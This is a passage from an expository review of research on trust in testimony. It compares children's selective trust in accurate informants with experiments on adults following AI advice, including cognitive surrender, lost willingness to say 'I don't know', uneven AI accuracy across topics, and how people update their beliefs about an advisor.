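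The children preferred to ask the informative animal and to accept its answers, and 98 of the 114 who gave a judgment said it was the best at explaining things. When the animals later gave competing names for unfamiliar objects, the children still favoured it. Another 110 children saw the second animal make obviously false claims, such as "a bird is a shoe", and preferred the animal that stated the obvious.

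A claim that contains more information has more ways of being wrong. A dibleur can't be a bird with a very long yellow beak unless it is a bird, so:

P(a bird with a very long yellow beak) ≤ P(a bird)

In a second study, however, 159 children judged that the speaker who gave the longer description knew more about dibleurs, even when the other speaker had contradicted that description by calling dibleurs fruits. Bernard and colleagues defend this inference by arguing that people who know a subject well find it easier to give details that fit together. The inference is much weaker for a chatbot, which can produce as much detail about a bylaw it gets wrong as about one it gets right.

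As the default view predicts, children in this study trusted speakers without first seeing a track record, and stopped trusting them after seeing obvious errors. But they also drew an inference from how much the speaker said, which goes beyond simple credulity. Before the animals named the unfamiliar objects, the experimenter had asked which animal was better at explaining, so the preference that children carried over to the naming was prompted.

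### Adults who stop saying "I don't know"

Most experiments on advice have people choose between their own answer and the advisor's, but an adult who is unsure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants that tested whether having an AI to consult makes people less willing to decline.

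All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, because a language model trained mostly on text is likely to make them up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. A blank or an "I don't know" counted as declining, and a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

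In the first experiment, half the participants could put each question to the live model, which failed to respond about a tenth of the time. The second experiment replaced the live model with recorded wrong answers. The third added payment for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Everyone also rated their confidence. The fourth dropped the confidence ratings, in case they encouraged guessing, and showed a reminder of the payment at every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

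| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
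| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI almost stopped declining to answer, whether they had asked for its answer or not. They answered more questions than people without it and got fewer right. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that some people must therefore have gone with the AI's answer when they would otherwise have reached the right one. They were also more confident. Without payment, confidence averaged 76 out of 100 for people with the AI and 30 for people without it.

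Payment helped a little. People who stood to lose money consulted the AI less (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment), and more of their answers were correct. In the fourth and fifth experiments they also declined to answer more often, though still far less than people without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would have less effect on how often people declined if they had the AI, but none of the three experiments showed this. At the average rates in the fourth experiment, someone without the AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, and someone with it would lose about 36 cents.

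In the last two experiments, payment improved accuracy only among people who had the AI. The improvement must therefore have come from how they treated its advice, so they could doubt it more than they did without payment. This fits the idea that doubt needs a trigger, though payments of a few cents had only a weak effect.

### Following wrong answers that people could check

A participant who has forgotten the turtle's colour cannot work it out. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, instead used problems that people can solve for themselves, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

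Shaw and Nave put a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each problem. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People could choose whether to consult it, and they did on more than half the problems. The table shows what they did after consulting it.

| Experiment | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination (points) |
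|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. In their first experiment, with 359 participants, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with one solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident (77% against 65%), and getting more wrong answers from the chatbot did not reliably lower their confidence. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

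In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants were paid for each correct answer and told straight away whether they had been right. They still followed most of the wrong advice, but their discrimination was more than four times that of the others. Learning the chatbot's track record from the feedback doesn't explain this difference. The chatbot was right or wrong at random, so participants could learn from its record to trust it less overall, but not which answers to reject. They also followed right advice slightly more often than the others did. They must have put more work into the problems themselves, and they also did better on the one problem that everybody worked on without the chatbot (64% against 42%). Since the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

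### When following the advice is reasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice usually makes sense, but argue that their results can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong. Whether a decision was sensible, though, depends on what the person could have known at the time, and these participants had no feedback showing that the AI was failing. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who thinks the AI is right three times in four should expect to gain 5 cents on each question by following it. Paid participants with the AI had an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so most of their answering was consistent with what they believed, even if it was a mistake to believe that the AI knew the colour of the turtle.

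Even that belief may have been reasonable. When the researchers put the same six questions to three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were often correct on every question except the one about Monica's car, which all three got wrong. Participants never learned which model they were consulting, so those who were used to a good one had some reason to expect a good answer.

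Shaw and Nave, who also say that surrender is not inherently irrational, included right answers as well as wrong ones, so it is possible to estimate when access to their chatbot pays. If *p* is the share of its answers that are right, and people go on using it as they did in the first experiment, their expected accuracy is:

71.0% × *p* + 31.5% × (1 − *p*)

When *p* is above about 36%, this exceeds the 45.8% that people scored alone. People averaged 51% even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and they would average 67% with one that was right 90% of the time. People might well use a more accurate chatbot differently, but the calculation shows how much the verdict on "surrender" depends on how many wrong answers the experimenter puts in.

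When questions are chosen because an advisor gets them wrong, anyone who relies on it will look gullible. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the AI is usually right. Without that test, their figures can't show how people do on ordinary questions.

This defence works best when errors are rare and hidden. It is weaker for the adults who accepted wrong solutions to problems they could have checked with a little arithmetic. It doesn't apply to the three-year-olds in the sticker game, because they kept looking where the adult told them to, even though they found the cup empty each time.

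## The view that people form one general impression and apply it to every topic

If people keep one overall track record for an advisor instead of a separate one for each topic, they can notice its errors without being asked and still believe claims they have no grounds for believing. For example, a user may carefully judge a chatbot's use of commas for months, then accept its wrong answer about a bylaw. Relying on one general impression does harm only if the advisor's accuracy differs from one topic to the next.

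### How much AI accuracy varies by topic

A language model's accuracy differs a good deal between domains. Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, turned entries from a July 2026 copy of Wikidata, a free database of facts, into 18,486 multiple-choice questions in 14 domains. They tested 18 language models that anyone can download. Every model scored at least 19 points higher in its best domain than in its worst, and for one model the gap was 36 points. Few users would have guessed that psychology and behaviour was the best domain for 17 of the 18 models, or that media, information and communication was the worst for 14.

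These models were fairly small and had step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the best got only 58% of the questions right. They could also answer "I don't know", which counted against their accuracy. Some of the weak domains may therefore be ones where a model declined to answer more often, which would not mislead a user.

The strongest models know more, but they are uneven too. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the leading models in six domains, including law, health and software engineering, came from three different laboratories, so a user could not have avoided the unevenness by picking the best model overall. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' late-2026 edition, dropped questions that had become too easy. The highest accuracy on it is 68%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Everyday questions are presumably easier than the ones that remain.

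The gaps are wider in practical work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported that the company's own AI agents, working on research tasks without help, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing software for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These rates are for completing tasks, not answering factual questions, so they can't be compared directly with the other figures. But a researcher who watched the agents monitor training runs and assumed they were that good at everything would overestimate their success rate at writing software for running finished models by 54 percentage points.

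A model's accuracy can also vary within a topic. When Chetvergov and colleagues reworded the instructions around their questions but left the questions unchanged, one model's accuracy fell by 26.5 points. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note that made-up claims become more common as a conversation gets longer and that early errors lead to later ones. Even a user who kept a separate record for every topic would be averaging over differences she couldn't see.

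### What a single impression costs

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on topic A and 40% of the time on topic B. A user working alone is right 60% of the time on both, and she has the same number of questions on each.

| What she does | Correct on A | Correct on B | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers alone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always follows the AI | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Follows the AI on A only | 90% | 60% | 75% |

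If her general impression exactly matches the AI's average accuracy, she believes it is right 65% of the time, which is off by 25 points on each topic. Because 65% is higher than her own 60%, she follows the AI on every topic and gains 5 points. She could have gained 15 by following it only where it is more accurate than she is.

The mix of questions also matters. If *q* is the share of questions that are about B, following the AI every time gives

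90% × (1 − *q*) + 40% × *q*

which falls below 60% once *q* passes 0.6. A user who formed her opinion on A and now asks mostly about B would do better without the AI. The reverse mistake is just as expensive. Somebody who first met the AI on topic B, and gave up on it, loses 30 points on every question about A.

Most users can't tell a right answer from a wrong one by reading it, but knowing the topic can also make up for that. Out of 100 questions, the AI gives 65 right answers, 45 of them on A, and 35 wrong ones, 5 of them on A. A user who follows it only on A follows 69% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of 55 points, without evaluating any of the answers. A user who follows every answer has a discrimination of zero.

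### One assistant, three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people judge an AI assistant separately on each topic. In the study, 240 American adults worked through three tasks with what looked like one assistant. The researchers had scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time when people judged whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when they planned a day's travel and 90% when they answered questions about pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, for a total of 7,200 rounds, and the order of the tasks varied between people.

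Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next question right. In every round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated the AI's chances again.

Biswas and colleagues reasoned that if people judged the AI separately on each task, their last rating in one task would not predict their first rating in the next. But someone who finished a task 10 points more optimistic than someone else started the next one about 3 points more optimistic, or about 4 in a simpler analysis that pooled everyone together. Among people with the same opinion of the AI at the end of the previous task, first ratings differed by no more than about 3 points across the three new tasks, so people did not anticipate that the assistant would be poor at grammar and good at pictures. This is understandable,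 since few people in 2026 would expect a language model to get most of its grammar wrong.

Participants who estimated the AI's accuracy to be 50 points higher had about two and a half times the odds of letting it answer. After the researchers controlled for these beliefs, participants who were more confident in their own ability were less likely to let the AI answer. The task also mattered, because at the same stated belief about the AI, the odds of handing over a picture question were about three times those for a grammar question. Differences in difficulty may explain part of this gap, since the researchers did not make the tasks equally hard and people may feel surer of their grammar. Still, whether participants used the AI did not depend only on a single impression of it.

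### How far a belief should move

The same experiment tested how quickly people learned within a task. As a standard, Biswas and colleagues used the Beta-Binomial rule, a form of Bayes' rule for counting successes. It treats a belief as though the person had already seen some number of right answers, *a*, and wrong ones, *b*. After *r* more right answers and *w* more wrong ones,

belief = (*a* + *r*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *r* + *w*)

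A person whose opinion of an AI is equivalent to having seen it give 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones expects it to be right 80% of the time. If it then gets one question right and three wrong, she should expect it to be right 9 ÷ 14, or 64%, of the time. The last column shows a person whose estimate changes half as much at each step.

| After | Bayesian belief | Half-rate belief |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 80% |
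| A right answer | 82% | 81% |
| First wrong answer | 75% | 78% |
| Second wrong answer | 69% | 75% |
| Third wrong answer | 64% | 72% |

How far she should move from 80% depends on how much imaginary experience that figure is based on. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones instead of 8 and 2, the same four answers would bring her down only to 78%. The researchers therefore had to measure the strength of each person's belief as well as its level. Before each task, they asked people what they would think of the AI if its next answer was right, and if it was wrong. The woman in the example should say 9 ÷ 11 (82%) and 8 ÷ 11 (73%). The gap between the two answers is always 1 ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1), so it is smaller for people with firmer opinions. Here it is one eleventh, which means *a* + *b* is 10.

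Participants adjusted their expectations in the right direction, but only 52% as far as the rule required. This shortfall matters more when someone starts with the wrong expectation. If the woman brought her 80% expectation to the grammar task, where the AI gets 3 of 10 answers right, the rule would lower it to 55%. An adjustment half that size would leave her at about 68%, more than twice the AI's actual accuracy.

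The half rate may overstate how slowly people learn. Many participants gave answers to the "what if" questions that made no sense under the rule, such as thinking better of the AI after a wrong answer, so the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 belief changes. Looser analyses used up to 6,560 and gave rates of 47% to 49%, so the exclusions didn't produce the result. Measurement error is a more serious worry, because two numbers on a slider are a noisy measure of how strongly someone holds a belief. Such errors usually flatten the estimated relationship between what people did and what they should have done, which would look the same as slow learning.

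### How much of the carryover comes from experience

A person who is optimistic about AI in general will give high ratings at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if she learns nothing from either. Such optimism must account for some of the 3 or 4 points. Biswas and colleagues gave everyone a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation, and each extra point on its five-point scale was associated with a first rating about 8 points higher. Their main analysis only partly adjusts for such lasting differences between people.

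A stricter analysis in their appendix compares each person only with herself, and the carryover shrinks to 0.4 points in 10, which could easily be chance. But this method probably errs in the other direction and underestimates carryover, because it has only two starting points to compare for each person. Beliefs move slowly, so someone who happens to start her second task hopeful tends to finish it hopeful too. Carryover should then raise her third starting point, but that point looks low compared with her high second one.

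The order of the tasks provides a better test because the researchers assigned it at random, so personality could not influence it. People who had just watched the AI get 90% right began the next task with expectations about 5 points higher than people who had just watched it get 30% right. Experience in one task therefore does affect expectations in the next, but the effect is small for a 60-point difference in accuracy. A one-point difference on the trust questionnaire went with a larger difference in expectations.

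The published coefficients imply that people rated the AI about 33 points higher at the end of the picture task than at the end of the grammar task. If that difference led to a 5-point difference at the start of the next task, the rough carryover rate was between 1 and 2 points in 10, about half the headline figure. The 33-point difference matters as much as the 5-point one, because within ten rounds the same people had formed quite different opinions of the same assistant on different tasks. They couldn't have done that if they had only one opinion of it to adjust.

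The experiment also helped them do this by showing them the correct answer after each round and asking them about the AI's accuracy more than 30 times, so their use of the track record was strongly prompted. It isn't clear whether the prompting increased or reduced the carryover. A question about how the AI will do "in the next trial" directs people's attention to the task in front of them, but someone who has just been moving a slider around 70 may put it near 70 again from habit. A user at home usually isn't asked about the AI's accuracy or shown the correct answer.

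Other experiments suggest that impressions can also spread from one AI system to others. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In a study by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully thought worse of AI systems in general, more so than people who had seen a human do the same. Some users may therefore attribute a chatbot's mistake to AI in general rather than to that particular chatbot.

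### When one impression is reasonable

Biswas and colleagues call full resetting the rational benchmark. That is right only if an assistant's accuracy on one task doesn't help predict its accuracy on another, and for real systems it usually does.

It can be reasonable to judge an assistant on one topic by its answers on another. Suppose strong and weak assistants are equally common. Strong ones are right on 80% of grammar questions and 70% of travel questions, and weak ones on 40% and 30%. A user who doesn't know which kind she has should expect it to be right on 50% of travel questions. If she then sees it get one grammar question right, the odds are two to one that it is strong, because strong assistants are right on grammar twice as often as weak ones. She should now expect it to be right on 57% of travel questions. If it had got the grammar question wrong, she should expect 40%.

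The models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested fit this picture fairly well. Excluding one that answered "I don't know" to most questions, their overall accuracy ranged from 23% to 58%, a spread about as wide as the largest gap between any one model's best and worst domains. So for someone trying an unfamiliar chatbot, finding out which model it is may matter as much as considering the topic. This argument weakens with use, because after a few months with the same chatbot she knows its general level and still needs to learn where it does better or worse than that.

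Small samples are another reason to pool evidence across topics. If an AI is right with probability *p* and a user has checked *n* of its answers on a topic, the standard error of her estimate of *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). With *p* at 60% and four answers checked, that is about 24 points, as large as many of the differences between domains. With 40 answers it drops to about 8, but a user is unlikely to check that many on a topic like bylaws. If she has checked four or five answers on each of ten subjects, she is better off relying on her overall impression and adjusting it slightly for each subject. An observer would see this as some carryover between subjects.

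In the experiment, good performance on one task did not predict good performance on the next, because the researchers had fixed the three accuracies in advance. Participants had no way of knowing that. Carrying their impressions from one task to the next misled them slightly, but I would not call it irrational on this evidence.

Chetvergov and colleagues also found that models tend to be weak in the same domains. They ranked the 14 domains by accuracy for each model, and the typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.86. A user who tracked accuracy by topic could therefore apply most of what she had learned when she changed chatbots, which someone with only a general impression of the old chatbot couldn't do.

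### Which questions people think are alike

Two lines of research from 2024 suggest that people's opinions of an advisor carry over from one subject to another, but only partly. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 judgments in which people learned how an advisor did on one question and predicted how it would do on another. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard AI tests. People's predictions were consistent enough for a computer model to forecast them from the text of the questions, which suggests that a right answer did not simply raise expectations by the same amount everywhere.

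The pattern did not match how language models succeed and fail. Vafa and colleagues found that when the stakes were high, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because people who had seen it succeed went on to use it for questions it got wrong. The models they tested, including GPT-4, are long out of date, and so is any list of the questions they get wrong. The finding about people is less dated, and it suggests that a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how useful it will be to someone who has to guess where it is accurate.

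Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux proposed that the mismatch arises because people expect an AI to find hard what humans find hard. An AI that fails at something easy for people would therefore seem incapable, and one that succeeds at something difficult would seem able to do anything people find easier. Their laboratory experiments supported this, as did a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Its users lost trust after unhelpful answers that were unlike anything a person would have said, even though these were no less helpful than the more humanlike answers they were compared with.

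Such inferences are usually sound about people, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. With an AI, they can lead users to overestimate or underestimate what it can do. For example, a language model may have read a great deal about the history of planning law and nothing about the rule on hens in the user's town. She might reasonably expect an assistant that can explain the history to know the rule too, because the rule would be the easier question for a person, who could find out with one phone call.

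### Whether children match questions to experts

Much of the research on children can't show whether people apply one general impression to every topic, because most selective trust tasks cover only one topic, the names of things. The model that Gelpí and colleagues fitted to data from children and adults has a single term for whether an informant is generally knowledgeable, so the assumption of one general impression is built into it.

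In experiments that do change the topic, children treat expertise in one area as fairly separate from expertise in another. In 2002, Donna Lutz and Frank Keil asked preschoolers whether a doctor or a car mechanic would know more about various things. Children as young as three had some sense of who knew what. In a 2013 experiment by Tamar Kushnir and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds met one person who could name things but not mend them and another who could do the reverse. They asked the first about names and took broken toys to the second. The children had no occupation or title to go by, so they had to judge from what each person had done.

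Other evidence supports a halo effect, in which one good quality makes people assume others. Patricia Brosseau-Liard and Susan Birch reported in 2010 that children could infer from someone's accuracy that she knew more in general and was nicer too. The two sets of results can be reconciled, because the children in Kushnir and colleagues' study saw each person fail at something and so learned where her knowledge stopped. A child who has only seen someone succeed has to guess the limits of that person's knowledge, and naturally guesses generously. Chatbot users nearly always have to make the same kind of guess about what a chatbot knows.

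People may generalise more from an advisor's failures than from its successes. Melissa Koenig and Vikram Jaswal (2011) asked whether children's expectations show a halo or, in their phrase, a "pitchfork". Preschoolers preferred an expert on dogs when they wanted to learn about dogs, but not when they wanted to learn about other subjects. If someone had been wrong about dogs, however, they trusted her less on other subjects too. An adult who treated a chatbot this way would trust it little more on bylaws for being good at commas, but would trust it less if it were bad at them. This is safer than the error usually associated with this view, which is trusting the chatbot on bylaws because it is good at commas, although she would miss some good advice. Applying the finding to chatbots also assumes that children think of a machine's knowledge as they think of a person's.

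### Forgetting the error on the next page

A well-known idea from folk psychology predicts the opposite. The novelist Michael Crichton observed in 2002 that a reader who finds a newspaper article on her own subject full of mistakes will still trust the paper on other subjects. He called this Gell-Mann amnesia, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. If it applies to chatbots, a pharmacist who catches one inventing a drug interaction will still believe what it tells her about unrelated subjects.

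Crichton's reader distrusts a newspaper's science coverage but still trusts its politics coverage. Someone who applied one general impression to every topic would distrust both, so her case is not an example of that, though people sometimes cite it as one. Her mistake is that she separates the two opinions too much. A newspaper has the same editors and deadlines on every page, so errors on one page are evidence about the others.

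Nobody seems to have tested the effect directly with AI. Biswas and colleagues come closest. They randomized the order of tasks, and their results give Crichton some support. The 5-point gap between people coming from the grammar task and those coming from the picture task is much closer to forgetting than to condemning the assistant outright. But the participants were not experts, and the experimenters told them about each mistake. A pharmacist finds the error herself, in a subject she cares about, and perhaps after nearly acting on it. She might remember it for longer, but she might also blame the difficulty of pharmacology and conclude that the chatbot can easily answer a simple question about hens.

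## Does asking children about accuracy change whom they believe?

The adults who did three tasks with one AI assistant rated its accuracy more than 30 times, so we can't tell how they would have treated it if they hadn't been asked. Many experiments on children have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because they ask a child which of two women was better at naming things before testing whose new words the child accepts. If the child prefers the accurate woman's words, the question may have contributed to that preference.

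The rival views predict different results when researchers don't ask children about accuracy. If children track accuracy on their own, they should choose the same words with or without the question, because it only brings out an opinion they already have. If they believe first and evaluate only when prompted, they should be less selective without the question, or not selective at all.

### How a question could create a preference

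A child who hears a woman call a spoon a duck may find it funny and think no more about it. If an adult then asks whether that woman was good at naming things, the child learns that the adult considers this important. She also has to recall who said what, which may help her remember it. Once she has said that one woman was better, she may feel bound to choose that woman's words.

Researchers can also make children look more selective by dropping those who answer the question wrongly from the analysis. Suppose 60 of 100 children know which woman was more accurate and accept her words 75% of the time, while the other 40 choose at random. The whole group accepts the accurate woman's words 65% of the time. Dropping the 40 raises the figure to 75%, though no child has behaved differently. *Trust in Testimony* found selective trust among children who had identified the accurate or inaccurate informant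 in both tasks, so this finding doesn't show what a typical child does.

### Holding the question back

Corriveau and Harris ran two experiments with the same films, and asked children about the women's accuracy only in the first. In that experiment, 20 three-year-olds and 24 four-year-olds watched one woman name four familiar objects correctly while the other got all four wrong. The experimenter asked whether each woman was "very good or not very good at naming these things", and then which was better. After that, the children heard the two women give competing names for new objects. They returned for more new objects a day later and a week later. They answered the explicit questions again at the end of each session, so every child had judged the women in three rounds before the last test.

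The second experiment had 20 three-year-olds and 22 four-year-olds. Nobody asked them which woman was better until the end of their last session. That session took place four days later for half the children and a week later for the rest. The table shows how often the children in each experiment chose to ask the accurate woman or accepted her name for a new object. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Age 3, judged the women first | Age 3, did not | Age 4, judged the women first | Age 4, did not |
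|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, same day | 76% | 79% | 84% | 81% |
| Endorse, same day | 78% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Ask, a week later | 69% | 65% | 80% | 75% |
| Endorse, a week later | 67% | 70% | 78% | 80% |

The children who had to judge the women first were more selective in four of the eight comparisons and less selective in the other four. On average, the two groups differed by less than one percentage point. If children were selective only because they had been asked to judge the women, the figures in the second and fourth columns should be close to 50%, but none is.

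The comparison is rough because it is between two separate experiments, and Corriveau and Harris did not randomly assign children to hear the question or not. The groups were also small, with 10 or 11 children behind each of the week-later figures in the second experiment, so any single comparison could easily miss a real effect of 10 points. It would be much less likely to miss an effect large enough to account for the whole preference.

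Children also kept their preference for the accurate woman for days. After hearing the women name familiar objects for about two minutes, they still preferred the accurate one a week later, although less strongly. Among children who returned after four days, the preference had hardly weakened. Three-year-olds in that group asked the accurate woman 75% of the time and accepted her names 81% of the time.

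The second experiment is better evidence about the effect of prompting than the first, because it removed the question about accuracy. In the first experiment, children who answered all the explicit questions correctly on the first day were more selective throughout than children who made mistakes. This could mean that prompting helped, but children who paid closer attention to the film would have answered more accurately and been more selective even if the question had no effect.

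Even there, the children got some prompting, because they had to name each familiar object after hearing both women's answers and say whom they would like to ask about each new one.

Susan Birch, Sophie Vauthier and Paul Bloom argued in the title of a 2008 paper that three- and four-year-olds "spontaneously" use other people's past performance. In one part of their study, described by Banerjee and Gangopadhyay, an accurate speaker and an inaccurate one each used the word "ferber" for a different object. The researchers then asked three-year-olds for the "cheena", a word neither speaker had used. A child who believed the accurate speaker could work out that this speaker's object already had a name, so the cheena must be the other one. The three-year-olds tended to choose that other object. A wish to be consistent can't easily explain this result, because the children couldn't answer by repeating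 what the accurate speaker had said.

### Comparing 63 papers

A single experiment with about 40 children can't rule out a modest effect of asking. Sobel and Finiasz analyzed data from 63 papers with 6,525 participants. They divided the studies into 666 results, each the score of one age group on one type of question in one condition, and tested which features of the studies went with better scores.

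Children did best on the explicit judgment question, which asked them directly who was better. Where the informants differed only in accuracy or expertise, children averaged 78% on that question and 67% on both the ask and endorse questions. So they could often say who was better, but made less use of this when deciding whom to ask or believe.

Scores on the explicit judgment question and the ask question rose with age, but scores on the endorse question did not. Sobel and Finiasz conclude that children can use other people's information selectively from an early age, and later develop an understanding of who knows what.

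Average endorsement scores may stay flat with age, even if ability improves, because researchers give older children harder tasks. A study of two-year-olds is likely to use a speaker who is always right or always wrong, whereas a study of five-year-olds may use speakers with mixed records or set accuracy against some other quality. When Pasquini and colleagues gave three- and four-year-olds the same task, the four-year-olds were more selective. A 2019 meta-analysis by Tong, Wang and Danovitch, which Sobel and Finiasz discuss, also found that endorsement improved with age. It covered only children aged three and over who had heard from two informants.

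About half of the 346 endorsement results came from studies that also asked children for an explicit judgment of accuracy. Asking for one made no detectable difference to whom children believed (p = 0.80). Asking before rather than after the test made no detectable difference either, and neither did excluding children who answered incorrectly. If each result is treated as independent, the published standard errors are consistent with an average effect of up to about five percentage points in either direction.

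The ask question did seem to affect whom children believed. Children were more likely to accept the better informant's word if they had first said whom they would ask, and the difference was larger among older children. Sobel and Finiasz suggest that children find it awkward to choose one person to ask and then accept the other's answer. They recommend that researchers not ask the same child both whom they would ask and whose answer they accept. This somewhat weakens the second experiment by Corriveau and Harris, which left out the accuracy question, which seems to make no difference, but kept the ask question, which may influence children's answers.

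The number of informants at the test also mattered. When two people gave competing names, children under four chose at close to chance. When only one person gave a name, children of every age did better than chance. Vanderbilt and colleagues' experiments would suggest the reverse, since children in them accepted a name from an inaccurate woman when nobody else offered one. Scoring may partly explain the discrepancy. If a lone accurate speaker teaches a word, a child who trusts every speaker gives the same answer as a child who has considered this speaker's record, and both count as correct.

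### What a comparison across studies can't show

Sobel and Finiasz compared studies that asked for explicit judgments with studies that didn't. These studies also differed in other ways, which can hide an effect of asking or create a false one. For example, even if asking raised selectivity by 10 points in every task, the other differences could hide that increase.

| | Not asked | Asked |
|---|---|---|
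| Easy task | 70% | 80% |
| Hard task | 50% | 60% |

Now suppose that researchers ask mostly in hard tasks, perhaps to check that the children have followed what happened. If three quarters of the studies that ask use the hard task, and only one quarter of the studies that don't ask use it, both groups average 65%. Asking would then appear to have no effect.

The same problem affects the apparent influence of the ask question. Researchers rarely put that question to children under three or to children with only one informant. Sobel and Finiasz controlled for age, but not for every other difference between the studies.

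Combining hundreds of conditions does tend to cancel out the quirks of single experiments, such as an unusual film or an unusually chatty experimenter. If asking children about accuracy explained most of their selectivity, the effect would therefore probably have shown up somewhere, unless researchers' choices happened to offset it almost exactly.

But the data can't show what asking about accuracy does when children have watched only one informant, because only four of the 174 results for explicit judgment came from such studies. A child who sees two informants disagree already has a reason to compare them, so asking about accuracy may add little. It could matter much more for a child with one informant or an adult with one chatbot.

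Krogh-Jespersen and Echols reported in 2018 that children's explicit assessments of a speaker's reliability affect their willingness to learn new words from her. Sobel and Finiasz had finished their literature search in December 2017, and their average over so many conditions could hide an effect limited to some of them. A child who decides on her own that a speaker is unreliable has also made an assessment, and it might affect her learning as much as one an adult asks for. The 2018 finding therefore doesn't necessarily support the view that children need a prompt to doubt a speaker.

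### Three gaps between knowing and doing

The claim that children "know but don't use" accuracy has three possible meanings, and each would produce a different pattern in the data.

| The gap | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| A child knows who was wrong but believes her anyway | She correctly says who was better, and even after saying so she doesn't favour that person's answers |
| A child avoids the person who was wrong but can't say who that was | She favours the better person's answers, but does badly on the explicit judgment question |
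| A child uses what she knows only when asked | She favours the better person's answers after the question, but not without it |

Only the last pattern would show that the question itself makes children selective. Most researchers have asked every child the same questions in the same order, so they can't detect this pattern.

### Knowing who was wrong and believing her anyway

Researchers have found this gap at age three and again from five to seven, but the evidence at four is weaker. In Pasquini and colleagues' study, the three-year-olds who showed this gap had answered questions about two women, one mostly accurate and one mostly inaccurate, just before the test. They mostly answered correctly but still didn't favour the names the more accurate one gave.

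Some of the five-year-olds tested by Schütte and colleagues also knew which woman was more accurate but had chosen the other woman's object.

*Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combined four studies with 374 children to follow the gap up to age seven. The informants differed in the size of their errors, which is harder to judge than whether someone called a spoon a duck.

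| Age | Said who was better | Would ask the better one | Accepted the better one's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49% | 51% | 46% |
| 5 | 62% | 59% | 50% |
| 6 | 77% | 68% | 58% |
| 7 | 88% | 80% | 59% |

Four-year-olds were at chance on all three measures, so they had no knowledge of who was more accurate to guide their choices. Five-year-olds could tell who was more accurate and preferred to ask that person, but they accepted her answers no more often than chance. Children's knowledge of who was more accurate improved much faster with age than their use of it. By seven, they nearly always knew who was more accurate but still accepted her answers only 59% of the time.

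A child who must choose between two answers, and has nothing else to go on, does best by always taking the more accurate informant's answer, even if that informant is only slightly more accurate and still often wrong. Caution alone would therefore not justify sometimes choosing the other answer. The seven-year-olds may have had their own ideas about the answers, or may have thought that an informant's small errors on one question were a poor guide to the next.

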